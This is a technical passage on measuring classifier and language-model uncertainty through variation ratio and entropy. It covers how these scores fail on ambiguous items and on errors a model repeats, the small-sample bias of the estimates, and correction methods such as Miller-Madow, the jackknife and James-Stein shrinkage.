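Outputs may also differ when they are all correct. Suppose a news classifier has to choose one topic for an article about a dispute between a government and its central bank. If five runs return "politics" and five return "economy", the variation ratio is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, even though an editor would accept either label. The calibration argument relies on each item having exactly one correct label, so it does not apply here.

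Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, illustrate this with the question "What is a date?". A model that gives several different but sensible answers has the same semantic entropy as one that gives equally varied nonsense. A model that mostly repeats one piece of nonsense has a lower entropy than either. Ilia and Aziz propose scoring each item by the share of sampled answers that are adequate,

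$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\,\text{answer } i \text{ is adequate}\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if a judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. They tested this score with ten sampled outputs per prompt from language models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. It had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous prompts. The judge in the main experiments was another language model, so some of the gain probably came from that model's knowledge rather than from a better treatment of variation. The models under test, from the OPT family of 2022, were also weak by current standards.

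A classifier with a fixed list of labels doesn't need such a judge if the user can say in advance which labels are acceptable together. For articles that fit both "politics" and "economy", adding the two labels' shares gives 1, so the variation ratio falls to 0. The user still has to identify those articles, and the scores offer little help. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well semantic entropy separates ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. With outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 on three question sets, close to guessing. Using the model's internal activations instead gave 0.73 on one of the sets but only 0.56 and 0.60 on the others.

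In their main experiment, Staliūnaitė and colleagues used six uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, to predict errors in question answering. The measures worked better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones, where the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was low or high. They also cite a stronger result by Tomov and colleagues (2025), who found that measures based on agreement between outputs performed almost at random on ambiguous question sets. Training separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions helped, but that requires questions labelled for ambiguity.

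### Ambiguous items and disputed labels

A test set usually records one label per item even when people disagree about it. Suppose 60% of trained readers would call a comment hateful and 40% would not, and the test set contains the label of one reader chosen at random. A classifier that always returns the majority view will be marked wrong 40% of the time. If its sampled outputs also split 60 to 40, its variation ratio is 0.4, which matches how often a reader will disagree with it. The classifier is calibrated in this sense, but it is flagging a comment that people disagree about, and a second reader can't settle that disagreement by checking the comment more carefully.

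*Why Don't You Know?* and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* differ on whether models vary on ambiguous material. The second paper covers yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students labelled 100 texts from each study under the same written rules. Gini impurity measured the models' disagreement on each text. It equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes, so it is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

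| Studies | Students unanimous | Students split |
|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement between students | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Lower agreement between students | 0.085 | 0.239 |

A value of 0.25 corresponds to about two dissenting models out of 13. These figures describe disagreement between models, which may differ from variation in one model's outputs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* adds that repeated runs of a single model can also signal ambiguity, but that their usefulness varies.

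People and models might find the same texts hard for the same reasons, so the pattern alone does not prove that the disputed texts lack a correct label. A further experiment makes ambiguous rules a more likely cause, at least for one of the studies. Clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most recent models also agreed more with the students under the new rules, though two small models did worse. When many flags fall on one kind of item, rewriting the labelling rules may therefore help more than reviewing the items one by one.

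*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models often answer just one arbitrary reading of an underspecified question. Their outputs then agree, and the uncertainty scores are lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Agreement between outputs is thus weak evidence that an item has only one reasonable reading. For clear questions with several valid answers, the paper finds that right answers have higher uncertainty scores, which overlap more with those of wrong answers.

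Disputed and mistaken reference labels also distort measurements of how well a score finds errors. Suppose a two-class classifier is wrong on 5% of items and a score detects those errors with an AUROC of 0.90. If 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random, about half of the apparent errors are really correct predictions, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.70. Disputes concentrated on items with varying outputs instead inflate the measured AUROC, because they add apparent errors with high scores.

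### Evidence from repeated labelling

Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, measured the entropy of labels that language models gave to 500 Boston police reports of encounters with the public. For each of four problems, such as homelessness or substance misuse, the models labelled the evidence in a report as positive, negative or inconclusive. Each combination of model and prompt labelled every report ten times, and two people without expert training labelled the same reports. Mean entropy was lower where the models' majority label matched the human one. This also held within each of the three labels, so the many easy negative reports do not explain it.

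Unanimous labels from GPT-4o show how much the error rate can vary at the same score. When all ten runs returned "negative", the label matched the human one in 98.9% to 100% of reports, depending on the problem. Unanimous "positive" labels matched in 91% of reports for homelessness and 90% for substance misuse. Unanimous "inconclusive" labels rarely matched in more than 70% to 80% of reports. The variation ratio is 0 in all these cases. The agreed label therefore helps predict errors, but neither measure uses it. A user can take the label into account by setting a separate threshold for each one or, as Relins and colleagues suggest for "inconclusive", by sending every item with that label to a person.

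These match rates come from a sample in which Relins and colleagues deliberately included many positive and inconclusive reports. Positive cases are rarer in ordinary police work, so a unanimous "positive" would probably be wrong more often there. The human labels were also open to dispute, since the two readers disagreed about substance misuse in 23.6% of reports and about each of the other problems in 10% to 11%, and the researchers chose the final label. The prompt's wording also strongly affected how much the sampled labels varied. In a larger set of 4,000 reports, the smallest model labelled 12% to 15% of reports negative all ten times under a prompt that quoted the labelling rules, and 81% to 91% under a prompt tailored to the model.

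*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* compares entropy with the modal share, the fraction of sampled answers that match the most common one, which equals one minus the variation ratio. GPT-4o-mini answered 400 reading questions ten times each, with part of the relevant passage removed. When the model saw only the first half of the passage, entropy explained 24% of the variance in accuracy and the modal share explained 19%. With only the first tenth, the figures were 25% and 21%. Entropy explained more of the variance than the modal share in every comparison, but most of the variance remained unexplained.

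This result does not show that entropy is better at finding wrong modal labels, because "accuracy" here means the share of the ten outputs that are right. For a calibrated model, that share averages $\sum_k p_k^2$, which depends on the whole distribution. It is 0.36 for (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and 0.28 for (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), while the modal answer is right 40% of the time in both cases. Entropy also differs between the two distributions, which gives it an advantage in predicting this kind of accuracy, but that advantage may not carry over to flagging wrong modal labels.

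The same experiment also tested the model without the passage. Of the questions the model always answered correctly with the full passage, it answered 95 consistently without it, and 41 of those answers were wrong. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for, the model gave the name of an Asian football body instead of the American Football Conference. Predictive entropy and variation ratio are both close to zero for such errors, so neither would have caught them.

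### How far a partial signal helps

Defenders of these scores can argue that, despite all these failures, a score is useful as long as it ranks errors above right answers more often than chance. The evidence supports the claim that these scores do so. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of at least 0.70 in all four of Ma and colleagues' tests, despite the unanimous errors, and Simhi and colleagues found that right answers were more certain overall than wrong ones.

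Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and the sampled outputs are unanimous for 30 of the wrong predictions and 720 of the right ones. Flagging every prediction with any disagreement sends 250 to a person, who can correct 70 errors. A random selection of 250 would contain about 25 errors.

The other 30 errors are beyond the reach of any threshold, because they have the same score as the 720 unanimous right answers. An average such as AUROC can hide them. If a share $w$ of the errors are repeated ones, then

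$$\mathrm{AUROC} = w A_{\text{repeated}} + (1-w) A_{\text{varying}},$$

where each $A$ is the AUROC for that group of errors against the same right answers. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, Tan and colleagues report 0.46 for repeated errors and 0.88 for varying ones. If 40% of the errors were repeated, the overall figure would be about 0.71, which looks respectable even though the score contributes nothing to finding that 40%. Only a test on the user's own items can show how large $w$ is, and it changes with the model and the prompt.

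AUROC gives every error the same weight, but in the police reports a missed case of mental illness may do far more harm than a false alarm. If every sampled output misses a case, that case ends up among the unanimous negatives, which Relins and colleagues propose to leave unchecked. In their sample, at most about 1% of GPT-4o's unanimous negatives differed from the human label. The same policy would miss many more errors with a classifier that repeated its mistakes as often as the question-answering models did.

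## How a small number of outputs distorts the measures

With only five or ten outputs, both measures are too low on average and vary a lot from one set of runs to the next. More runs fix these problems, although they cannot expose an error that a classifier repeats every time. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) puts the usual number of outputs in work on language models at about ten, and *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) uses five random passes by default for its image networks. The calculations below assume that the runs are independent and share the same settings.

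### Why measured entropy is too low

The entropy estimated from a single output is always 0 because there is no other output to differ from it. Two outputs can differ, but they often match. Entropy estimated from a few outputs is therefore too low on average. The shortfall shrinks as outputs are added, but it never quite reaches zero because of Jensen's inequality.

Write $\hat p_k$ for the observed share of label $k$ among $N$ outputs. Over many repetitions $\hat p_k$ averages exactly $p_k$, so the shares themselves have no bias. Entropy, however, is a concave function: its graph bends downwards, like an arch. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function over scattered points is at most its value at the average point. The observed shares scatter around the true ones, so their entropies average less than the true entropy. The exact gap is

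$$H(p) - \mathbb{E}[H(\hat p)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k \ln \frac{\hat p_k}{p_k}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over repetitions. The sum on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the observed shares are from the true ones. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise.

A Taylor expansion gives the approximate size of the gap. The contribution of one class to the entropy is $f(p) = -p \ln p$, whose second derivative is $-1/p$. Scatter with variance $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_k)$ therefore changes the average contribution by about $-\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_k)/(2p_k)$. For counted labels the variance is $p_k(1-p_k)/N$, and adding up the classes gives

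$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k) = -\frac{K-1}{2N}.$$

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) derives the same term and traces it to work by Miller in 1955. $K$ counts only the labels the classifier has some chance of returning for the item. The term does not depend on how the probability is divided among those labels, so five outputs for any item with two possible labels should give an entropy about 0.1 nats too low.

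Averaged estimates follow the same argument with a different variance. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean probability of label $k$ over unlimited runs and $\sigma_k^2$ its variance between runs. The mean of $N$ vectors has variance $\sigma_k^2/N$ for label $k$, so

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\mu_k}.$$

Counted labels are the special case in which every run returns a one-hot vector, with 1 for one label and 0 for the rest. The variance is then $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$, and the formula becomes $-(K-1)/(2N)$ again.

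Real vectors usually vary much less than that. Take two classes with mean probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between passes. At $N = 5$ the bias is about

$$-\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{0.01}{0.7}+\frac{0.01}{0.3}\right) = -0.005 \text{ nats},$$

against −0.1 for counted labels. Drawing labels from the same vectors can never reduce the bias, because the draws add scatter to the shares without changing their mean.

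Mutual information has the same bias, because its first term is the entropy of the mean vector and its second term, an ordinary average, is unbiased. When the passes differ only slightly, mutual information is about $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2/\mu_k$, and its estimate is too low by a fraction of roughly $1/N$. In the example, mutual information is about 0.024 nats, and the estimate from five passes is about a fifth too low on average.

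Mutual information computed from counted labels has an error in the other direction. Suppose a user draws five labels under each of two prompts and subtracts the average entropy within prompts from the entropy of all ten labels. The entropies within prompts are underestimated more because they are based on fewer labels, so the difference is too high on average. If both prompts produce the two labels with the same 80% and 20% probabilities, the wording has no effect and the true mutual information is zero, but the estimate averages 0.06 nats. Arora and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated a study of how strongly nouns' grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives that modify them. The plug-in estimate for Italian was 20% of the maximum possible, and a better estimator reduced it to 11%.

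### Why the variation ratio is too low

The variation ratio is 1 minus the largest observed share of any label. That share is at least as large as the observed share of the label that is truly most likely, and it is larger whenever another label comes out ahead by chance. On average, the largest observed share is therefore higher than the largest true share, and the variation ratio is too low.

An even split between two classes shows the effect at its strongest. Five outputs can form 32 equally likely sequences of A and B. Two are unanimous, ten split 4 to 1 and twenty split 3 to 2, with variation ratios of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The mean is

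$$\frac{2 \times 0 + 10 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 0.4}{32} = 0.31,$$

against a true value of 0.5. No set of five can even reach 0.5. The entropies of the three patterns are 0, 0.50 and 0.67 nats, which average 0.58 against a true 0.69.

If a classifier gives an item one label with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, five sampled outputs split 5–0 with probability 0.328, 4–1 with probability 0.416 and 3–2 with probability 0.256, whichever label is in the majority. The mean estimated variation ratio is 0.19, close to the true value of 0.2, but the mean estimated entropy is 0.38 nats, compared with a true value of 0.50.

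| True shares | True variation ratio | Mean from five labels | True entropy (nats) | Mean from five labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The bias of the variation ratio differs greatly between items. With two classes, it comes entirely from sets of outputs in which the less likely label appears more often. Such sets are common when the split is nearly even and very rare when it is 95 to 5. The true values of the first and third items differ by 0.30, but their mean estimates differ by only 0.13. The mean entropy estimate is about 0.12 nats too low for each of the first three items and 0.08 nats too low for the last, so the differences among the first three are almost unchanged.

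The two biases also shrink at different rates. For large $N$, doubling $N$ roughly halves the entropy bias. For an evenly split item, the bias in the variation ratio is about $0.4/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. With 20 outputs, the mean variation ratio is still only 0.41. For an item with a clear majority, the bias in the variation ratio quickly becomes negligible as $N$ grows.

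These errors can mislead a user who checks calibration with the Hellman-Raviv bound, which limits the error rate to about 0.72 times the true mean entropy. If every item were evenly split between two classes, a calibrated classifier would be wrong 50% of the time, but the mean entropy estimated from five outputs per item would put the limit at 42%. The user would wrongly conclude that the classifier was poorly calibrated.

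Scores based on different numbers of outputs are not comparable either. Suppose one of five replies from a language model contains no readable label and the user computes the entropy from the other four. For an item with label shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the mean estimated entropy falls from 0.38 to 0.35 nats. Items with more unreadable replies will therefore tend to look more certain.

### Worst-case bounds for entropy

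The approximation $-(K-1)/(2N)$ is inaccurate when a label is rare. An item with label shares of 0.99 and 0.01 has a true entropy of 0.056 nats. At $N = 5$, the formula gives a bias of −0.1, which would make the average estimate negative, but the actual bias is −0.031.

Extending the expansion does not solve the problem. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, give the next term, which Harris derived:

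$$\frac{1}{12N^2}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{p_k}\right).$$

This term improves the prediction for the first three items in the table. For shares of 0.99 and 0.01 it adds another −0.33 nats, because $1/p_k$ grows without limit as a label becomes rarer. Nobody can compute the term for a real item, since it depends on the unknown $p_k$.

If the true shares are known, as in an invented example, a finite sum gives the exact bias:

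$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{N} f\!\left(\frac{j}{N}\right)\binom{N}{j}p_k^{\,j}(1-p_k)^{N-j} - f(p_k)\right], \qquad f(x) = -x\ln x .$$

The inner sum runs over the number of times $j$ that label $k$ can appear. For unknown shares, Jiao and colleagues give a bound that holds for every distribution over $K$ labels:

$$0 \le H(p) - \mathbb{E}[H(\hat p)] \le \ln\left(1+\frac{K-1}{N}\right).$$

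This bound follows from the exact gap given earlier. By Jensen's inequality, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is at most $\ln \sum_k \hat p_k^2/p_k$. Applying the inequality again moves the average inside the logarithm, where the sum averages $1 + (K-1)/N$. The same steps work for averaged vectors and give a bound of $\ln(1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sigma_k^2/\mu_k)$. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, this bound is 0.0095 nats.

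With two classes, entropy computed from label counts is too low on average by at most 0.18 nats for five outputs, 0.10 for ten and 0.05 for twenty. With ten classes, the limits are 1.03, 0.64 and 0.37 nats. The actual bias is sometimes close to the limit. For example, five labels drawn from ten equally likely classes give a mean entropy of 1.35 nats, which is 0.95 below the true value of 2.30.

The limits depend on the ratio of the number of classes $K$ to the number of outputs $N$, so a number of outputs that is enough for two classes may be far too small for fifty. As Jiao and colleagues report, Paninski (2003) showed that the number of outputs must grow faster than the number of classes for the worst-case error to vanish.

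### Random variation between sets of runs

Bias is the average error, and a single estimate may be off by much more. For the item with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, entropy estimated from five outputs has a bias of −0.12 nats and a standard deviation of 0.27. The variation ratio, whose true value is 0.2, has a bias of only −0.01 but a standard deviation of 0.15. Raising $N$ to 20 reduces the entropy's bias to −0.03 nats and its standard deviation to 0.13. The bias falls faster than the standard deviation, so random variation makes up most of the remaining error.

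Jiao and colleagues also bound the variance, but their bound is too loose to help here. At $N = 5$ it allows a standard deviation of up to 0.72 nats, which is larger than the whole range of two-class entropy.

No formula applied to the counts can remove the bias for every distribution. The average of any such formula is a polynomial of degree at most $N$ in the true shares, but neither measure is a polynomial, because entropy contains logarithms and the variation ratio has a corner where two labels tie for most likely. Corrections can reduce the bias, but they can also increase the variance. In simulations with ten outputs, McCabe and Huang found that when there were more possible labels than outputs, the entropy estimators with the least bias tended to have the most variance.

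### False unanimity and coarse scores

For an item with label shares of 0.8 and 0.2, five sampled outputs all give the same label 33% of the time. Both measures are then 0, the same as for an item on which the classifier never varies. The table shows how often this happens with two classes.

| True share of the less likely label | 5 outputs | 10 outputs | 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
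| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

If five sampled outputs all give the same label, the estimated variation ratio is 0, but the true value could be well above 0. Even if the classifier gave other labels 45% of the time, all five outputs would still give that same label about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% upper confidence limit for the share of other labels is 0.45. The limit falls to 0.26 after ten identical labels and to 0.14 after twenty.

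Some unanimous errors would therefore have shown disagreement after a few more runs. Even the stricter test that Tan and colleagues used, which requires 15 matching answers, does not exclude all of these errors, because a model that gives an answer with a probability of 0.95 will give it in all 15 runs 46% of the time.

Scores computed from counts are also coarse. With two classes and five outputs, the variation ratio can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, so thousands of items have at most three distinct scores between them. Ten outputs allow six values and twenty allow eleven. More classes help a little. With at least five classes, five outputs allow five values of the variation ratio and seven of entropy, because entropy also differs between a 3-2 split and a 3-1-1 split, and between 2-2-1 and 2-1-1-1.

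A small number of outputs can produce only a few distinct scores, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Suppose the less likely of two labels has a probability of 0.05 on every correctly classified item and 0.3 on every misclassified one. With five outputs, flagging any disagreement flags 83% of the misclassified items and 23% of the correct ones. Flagging only 3-2 splits reduces these figures to 44% and 2%. A user who can review 10% of the correct items has no threshold that flags close to that share.

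### Answers that never appear

When an item has many possible answers, most of the bias comes from those that the sample misses. An answer with probability $p_k$ is absent from $N$ outputs with probability $(1-p_k)^N$. The total probability of the missing answers is therefore, on average,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(1-p_k)^N .$$

McCabe and Huang build their estimator around the missing mass, the probability that the next output gives an answer not yet seen. For two labels with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected missing mass is 0.07 after $N = 5$ outputs. For a hundred equally likely answers, it is 0.90 after $N = 10$. Entropy computed from the counts cannot exceed $\ln N$, which is 2.30 nats for ten outputs, while the true entropy of the hundred answers is 4.61 nats.

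When a small sample misses rare labels, it can reverse the entropy ranking of two items. Suppose item X splits evenly between two labels, while item Y has one label at 0.8 and ten others at 0.02 each. Y has the higher true entropy, 0.96 nats against 0.69. Five outputs usually include at most two of Y's rare labels, so Y's mean estimate is 0.47, below X's 0.58. The reversal may help find errors. If the classifier is calibrated, X's modal label is wrong half the time and Y's 20% of the time, so the biased estimate ranks the riskier item first.

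McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that plug-in entropy estimates were too low on average at the sample sizes researchers normally use. They ran five language models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions and grouped the answers by meaning. They then compared the plug-in entropy of 5 to 100 outputs with a reference value computed from 100 outputs and the probabilities the model assigned to them.

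The size of the error depended heavily on the questions. With ten outputs, the mean squared error for Gemma-3-12B was 0.09 on one general question set and 1.79 on a biomedical set, where a question could have up to 15 reference answers. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.3 and 1.3, presumably in nats, and include random variation as well as bias. The reference entropy, estimated from 100 outputs, can also be too low because those outputs may miss some answers. McCabe and colleagues warn that a grouping method can push entropy up if it separates answers with the same meaning.

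Access to probabilities does not solve this problem for free text. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the user learns probabilities only for the sequences the model generated, which may be a tiny fraction of those it could generate. McCabe and colleagues found that semantic entropy computed from these probabilities had the same shortfall as the version computed from counts. By contrast, a classifier that returns a vector over a fixed list of labels gives a probability for every label on each run, including labels that would never turn up in a small sample.

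In another experiment, with longer texts, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer exam questions with written-out reasoning, and estimated the entropy of its responses from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples. The estimate rose consistently with the number of samples. Yang and colleagues conclude that small samples miss the long tail of improbable responses.

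That explanation needs some care, because the estimate they criticise averages the surprise, $-\ln p$, of the sampled texts instead of counting answers. In principle this average is unbiased at any sample size, since every sampled text has the same expected surprise. But if a few rare responses contribute much of the entropy, most small sets of samples can still give estimates below the true value, which could produce a rising curve. The experiment supports the general warning about rare answers, but it doesn't measure the bias of counted labels.

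### The effect on ranking

Flagging errors depends on the order of the scores, which can be right even if every score is too low. With two classes and the same $N$ for every item, entropy and variation ratio still rank items identically, so the difference in their biases does not affect the AUROC. A small $N$ lowers the AUROC because random variation makes the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap more.

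Take the earlier example, in which the less likely label has a true share of 0.05 on every right item and 0.3 on every wrong one. The deployed predictions stay fixed, so new outputs change the scores but not which predictions are right. With true values, every wrong prediction scores above every right one and the AUROC is 1.0. Five counted labels give these distributions:

| Split of five outputs | Variation ratio | Right items | Wrong items |
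|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 0 | 77.4% | 17.1% |
| 4-1 | 0.2 | 20.4% | 38.9% |
| 3-2 | 0.4 | 2.3% | 44.1% |

A wrong item scores higher than a right one if it splits 4-1 and the right one is unanimous, or if it splits 3-2 and the right one does not. The probability of this is

$$0.389 \times 0.774 + 0.441 \times (0.774 + 0.204) = 0.73.$$

The two items tie with probability 0.22, and half of that counts towards the AUROC, which is therefore 0.84. Ties account for about 0.11 of the 0.16 by which the AUROC falls short of 1, and the rest comes from the 5% of pairs in which the correctly classified item scores higher.

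With 20 outputs, the AUROC rises to 0.99 and ties fall to 1.5% of pairs. However, the gap between the groups in this example is wide, so the last column below repeats the calculation with the less likely label's probability on wrong items lowered from 0.3 to 0.15. True values would again give an AUROC of 1.0.

| Outputs per item | AUROC, wrong items at 0.3 | AUROC, wrong items at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
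| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

A low AUROC from five outputs per item may mean that the classifier's variation is a poor guide to its errors, or that it is a good guide but five outputs are too few to show it. Repeating the test with more outputs on the same items can distinguish the two. The AUROC will rise clearly if five outputs were too few, and will level off at a low value if the variation is a poor guide.

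Averaging probability vectors avoids most of this loss. If the vectors in the first example had a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the mean of five would have a standard deviation of 0.045, which is small compared with the gap of 0.25 between right and wrong items. The AUROC would therefore be close to 1. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues' results on small photographs also suggest that averaged vectors settle quickly. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.026 with one pass, 0.009 with five and 0.007 with ten. They did not test how well the scores ranked wrong predictions above right ones, which may need more passes than calibration does.

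## Correcting the estimates

Entropy estimated from a few outputs is too low on average. Ecologists, neuroscientists and geneticists, who also work with small samples, have developed many ways to raise the estimate. A correction can bring the estimates closer to the true values without improving the ranking of wrong predictions above right ones, and vice versa. For example, adding 0.1 nats to every item's entropy may make every value more accurate, but it doesn't change the order of the items, so the AUROC stays the same.

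### The corrections applied to one item

Suppose five outputs for an item contain label A three times and labels B and C once each. The plug-in entropy is 0.95 nats and the variation ratio is 0.4. The table shows the corrected entropy for classifiers with three and ten classes. An asterisk marks values above the largest possible entropy.

| Estimate (nats) | Three classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
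| Plug-in | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Miller-Madow | 1.15* | 1.15 |
| Jackknife | 1.36* | 1.36 |
| Pseudo-count of 1/K per label | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Pseudo-count of 1 per label | 1.04 | 2.15 |
| James-Stein | 1.10 | 1.87 |
| Chao-Shen | 1.49* | 1.49 |
| Largest possible entropy | 1.10 | 2.30 |

**Miller-Madow.** The bias of the plug-in estimate is roughly $-(K-1)/(2N)$, where $K$ counts only the labels that the classifier might return for this item. Nobody knows that number, so the Miller-Madow correction uses $m$, the number of different labels observed:

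$$\hat H_{\mathrm{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{m-1}{2N}.$$

The item has three observed labels, so the correction adds 2/10 = 0.2 nats. With three classes, this pushes the estimate above the maximum of $\ln 3$, so the user has to cap it there. A unanimous item has $m = 1$ and stays at 0. For an item with true shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction raises the average estimate from 0.38 to 0.45 nats, and the true value is 0.50. The correction helps less when the second label is rare. With shares of 0.95 and 0.05, it raises the average only from 0.12 to 0.14, and the true value is 0.20.

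**The jackknife.** Maurice Quenouille introduced this method of reducing bias in 1949, long before dropout existed. It recomputes the estimate $N$ times, leaving out one output each time, and combines the average of those results, $\bar H_{-1}$, with the original:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{J}} = N\hat H - (N-1)\bar H_{-1}.$$

If the bias is $c/N$ for some constant $c$, it cancels, because $N \cdot c/N$ equals $(N-1) \cdot c/(N-1)$. In the example, leaving out an A gives counts of 2, 1 and 1, and leaving out B or C gives counts of 3 and 1. The average entropy over the five omissions is 0.8488 nats, so the corrected value is $5 \times 0.9503 - 4 \times 0.8488 = 1.36$ nats.

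The jackknife also works for dropout sampling, where it leaves out one probability vector at a time. Suppose five passes give A probabilities of 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, with the rest going to B. The entropy of the mean vector is 0.611 nats, and the jackknife raises it to 0.614. The entropy of an averaged vector has so little bias that the correction is seldom worth making.

**Pseudo-counts.** A Dirichlet prior is a probability distribution over the possible sets of label shares. In practice it adds an imaginary count $a$ to every label before computing the shares:

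$$\tilde p_k = \frac{y_k + a}{N + Ka},$$

where $y_k$ is the number of outputs with label $k$. With three classes and $a = 1$, the shares become 4/8, 2/8 and 2/8. With ten classes, the seven labels that never appeared receive 7/15 of the probability between them, and the entropy more than doubles.

This correction assumes that every label on the list is plausible for the item. When that is false, the estimate can be much worse than the plug-in one. Five unanimous outputs from a ten-class classifier give an estimated entropy of 1.99 nats with $a = 1$, even if the classifier never returns any other label. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (Hausser and Strimmer, 2008) tested pseudo-counts of 1/2 and 1 in simulations with 1,000 classes. Both did very well when the probability was spread fairly evenly, but failed completely when a few classes had nearly all of it, as with most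 items given to an accurate classifier.

*Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) explains the problem through the entropy that the prior implies. For ten classes and $a = 1$, the prior implies a mean entropy of 1.93 nats with a standard deviation of only 0.15, so five outputs can do little to move the estimate away from that mean. The paper builds on a remedy by Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, which mixes priors with many values of $a$ so that all entropies from 0 to $\ln K$ are about equally likely beforehand. This remedy was among the three best methods in Hausser and Strimmer's simulations, although their own method ran about 1,000 times faster.

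**James-Stein shrinkage.** Hausser and Strimmer's method chooses the amount of smoothing from the counts themselves. It mixes the observed shares with an even split over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{\lambda}{K} + (1-\lambda)\hat p_k, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\sum_k \hat p_k^2}{(N-1)\sum_k (\hat p_k - 1/K)^2},$$

with $\lambda$ capped at 1. The weight $\lambda$ is large when random variation could account for most of the distance between the observed shares and an even split. For the example with ten classes, $\lambda$ is 0.41 and A's share falls from 0.6 to 0.39.

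With three classes, the formula gives 1.31, which the cap reduces to 1. The corrected shares are 1/3 each, so label A loses its lead. The corrected shares come out equal whenever the observed shares are no more uneven than random draws from an even split would be on average. A unanimous item has $\lambda = 0$ and keeps its entropy of 0, which avoids the worst failure of pseudo-counts. The method requires a known list of classes, which is usually available for a classifier but not for free text.

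**Coverage.** The remaining estimators allow for answers that the sample has missed. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing probability is $f_1/N$, where $f_1$ is the number of labels that appear exactly once. In the example it is 2/5. The Chao-Shen estimator first multiplies the observed shares by the remaining 0.6, which gives $\tilde p_k$ values of 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12, and then computes

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{CS}} = -\sum_{k\ \text{observed}} \frac{\tilde p_k \ln \tilde p_k}{1-(1-\tilde p_k)^N}.$$

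The denominator is the chance that a label with share $\tilde p_k$ appears at least once in the sample. A label with a share of 0.12 appears in only 47% of sets of five outputs, so each one we observe represents about two such labels, and the correction roughly doubles its contribution.

This reasoning fails for a three-class classifier because all the labels have already appeared. The estimator still reserves 40% of the probability for unseen labels and gives an impossible entropy of 1.49 nats. McCabe and Huang also point out that the formula is undefined when every output is different, because it divides zero by zero.

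### Accurate values and good rankings

The Miller-Madow correction cannot change the AUROC when every item has five outputs. Five outputs can form only seven patterns of label counts, which in order of increasing entropy are 5, 4-1, 3-2, 3-1-1, 2-2-1, 2-1-1-1 and 1-1-1-1-1. The correction adds 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 nats respectively, so it preserves the order of the items, and the AUROC depends only on that order.

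With ten outputs, the correction can change the order of the items and may make it worse. A 6-4 split has an entropy of 0.67 nats and an 8-1-1 split has 0.64. Correction raises these to 0.72 and 0.74. If the classifier is calibrated and the observed shares are close to the true ones, the modal label is wrong about 40% of the time for the first item and 20% for the second, so the correction has ranked the item less likely to be mislabeled above the other.

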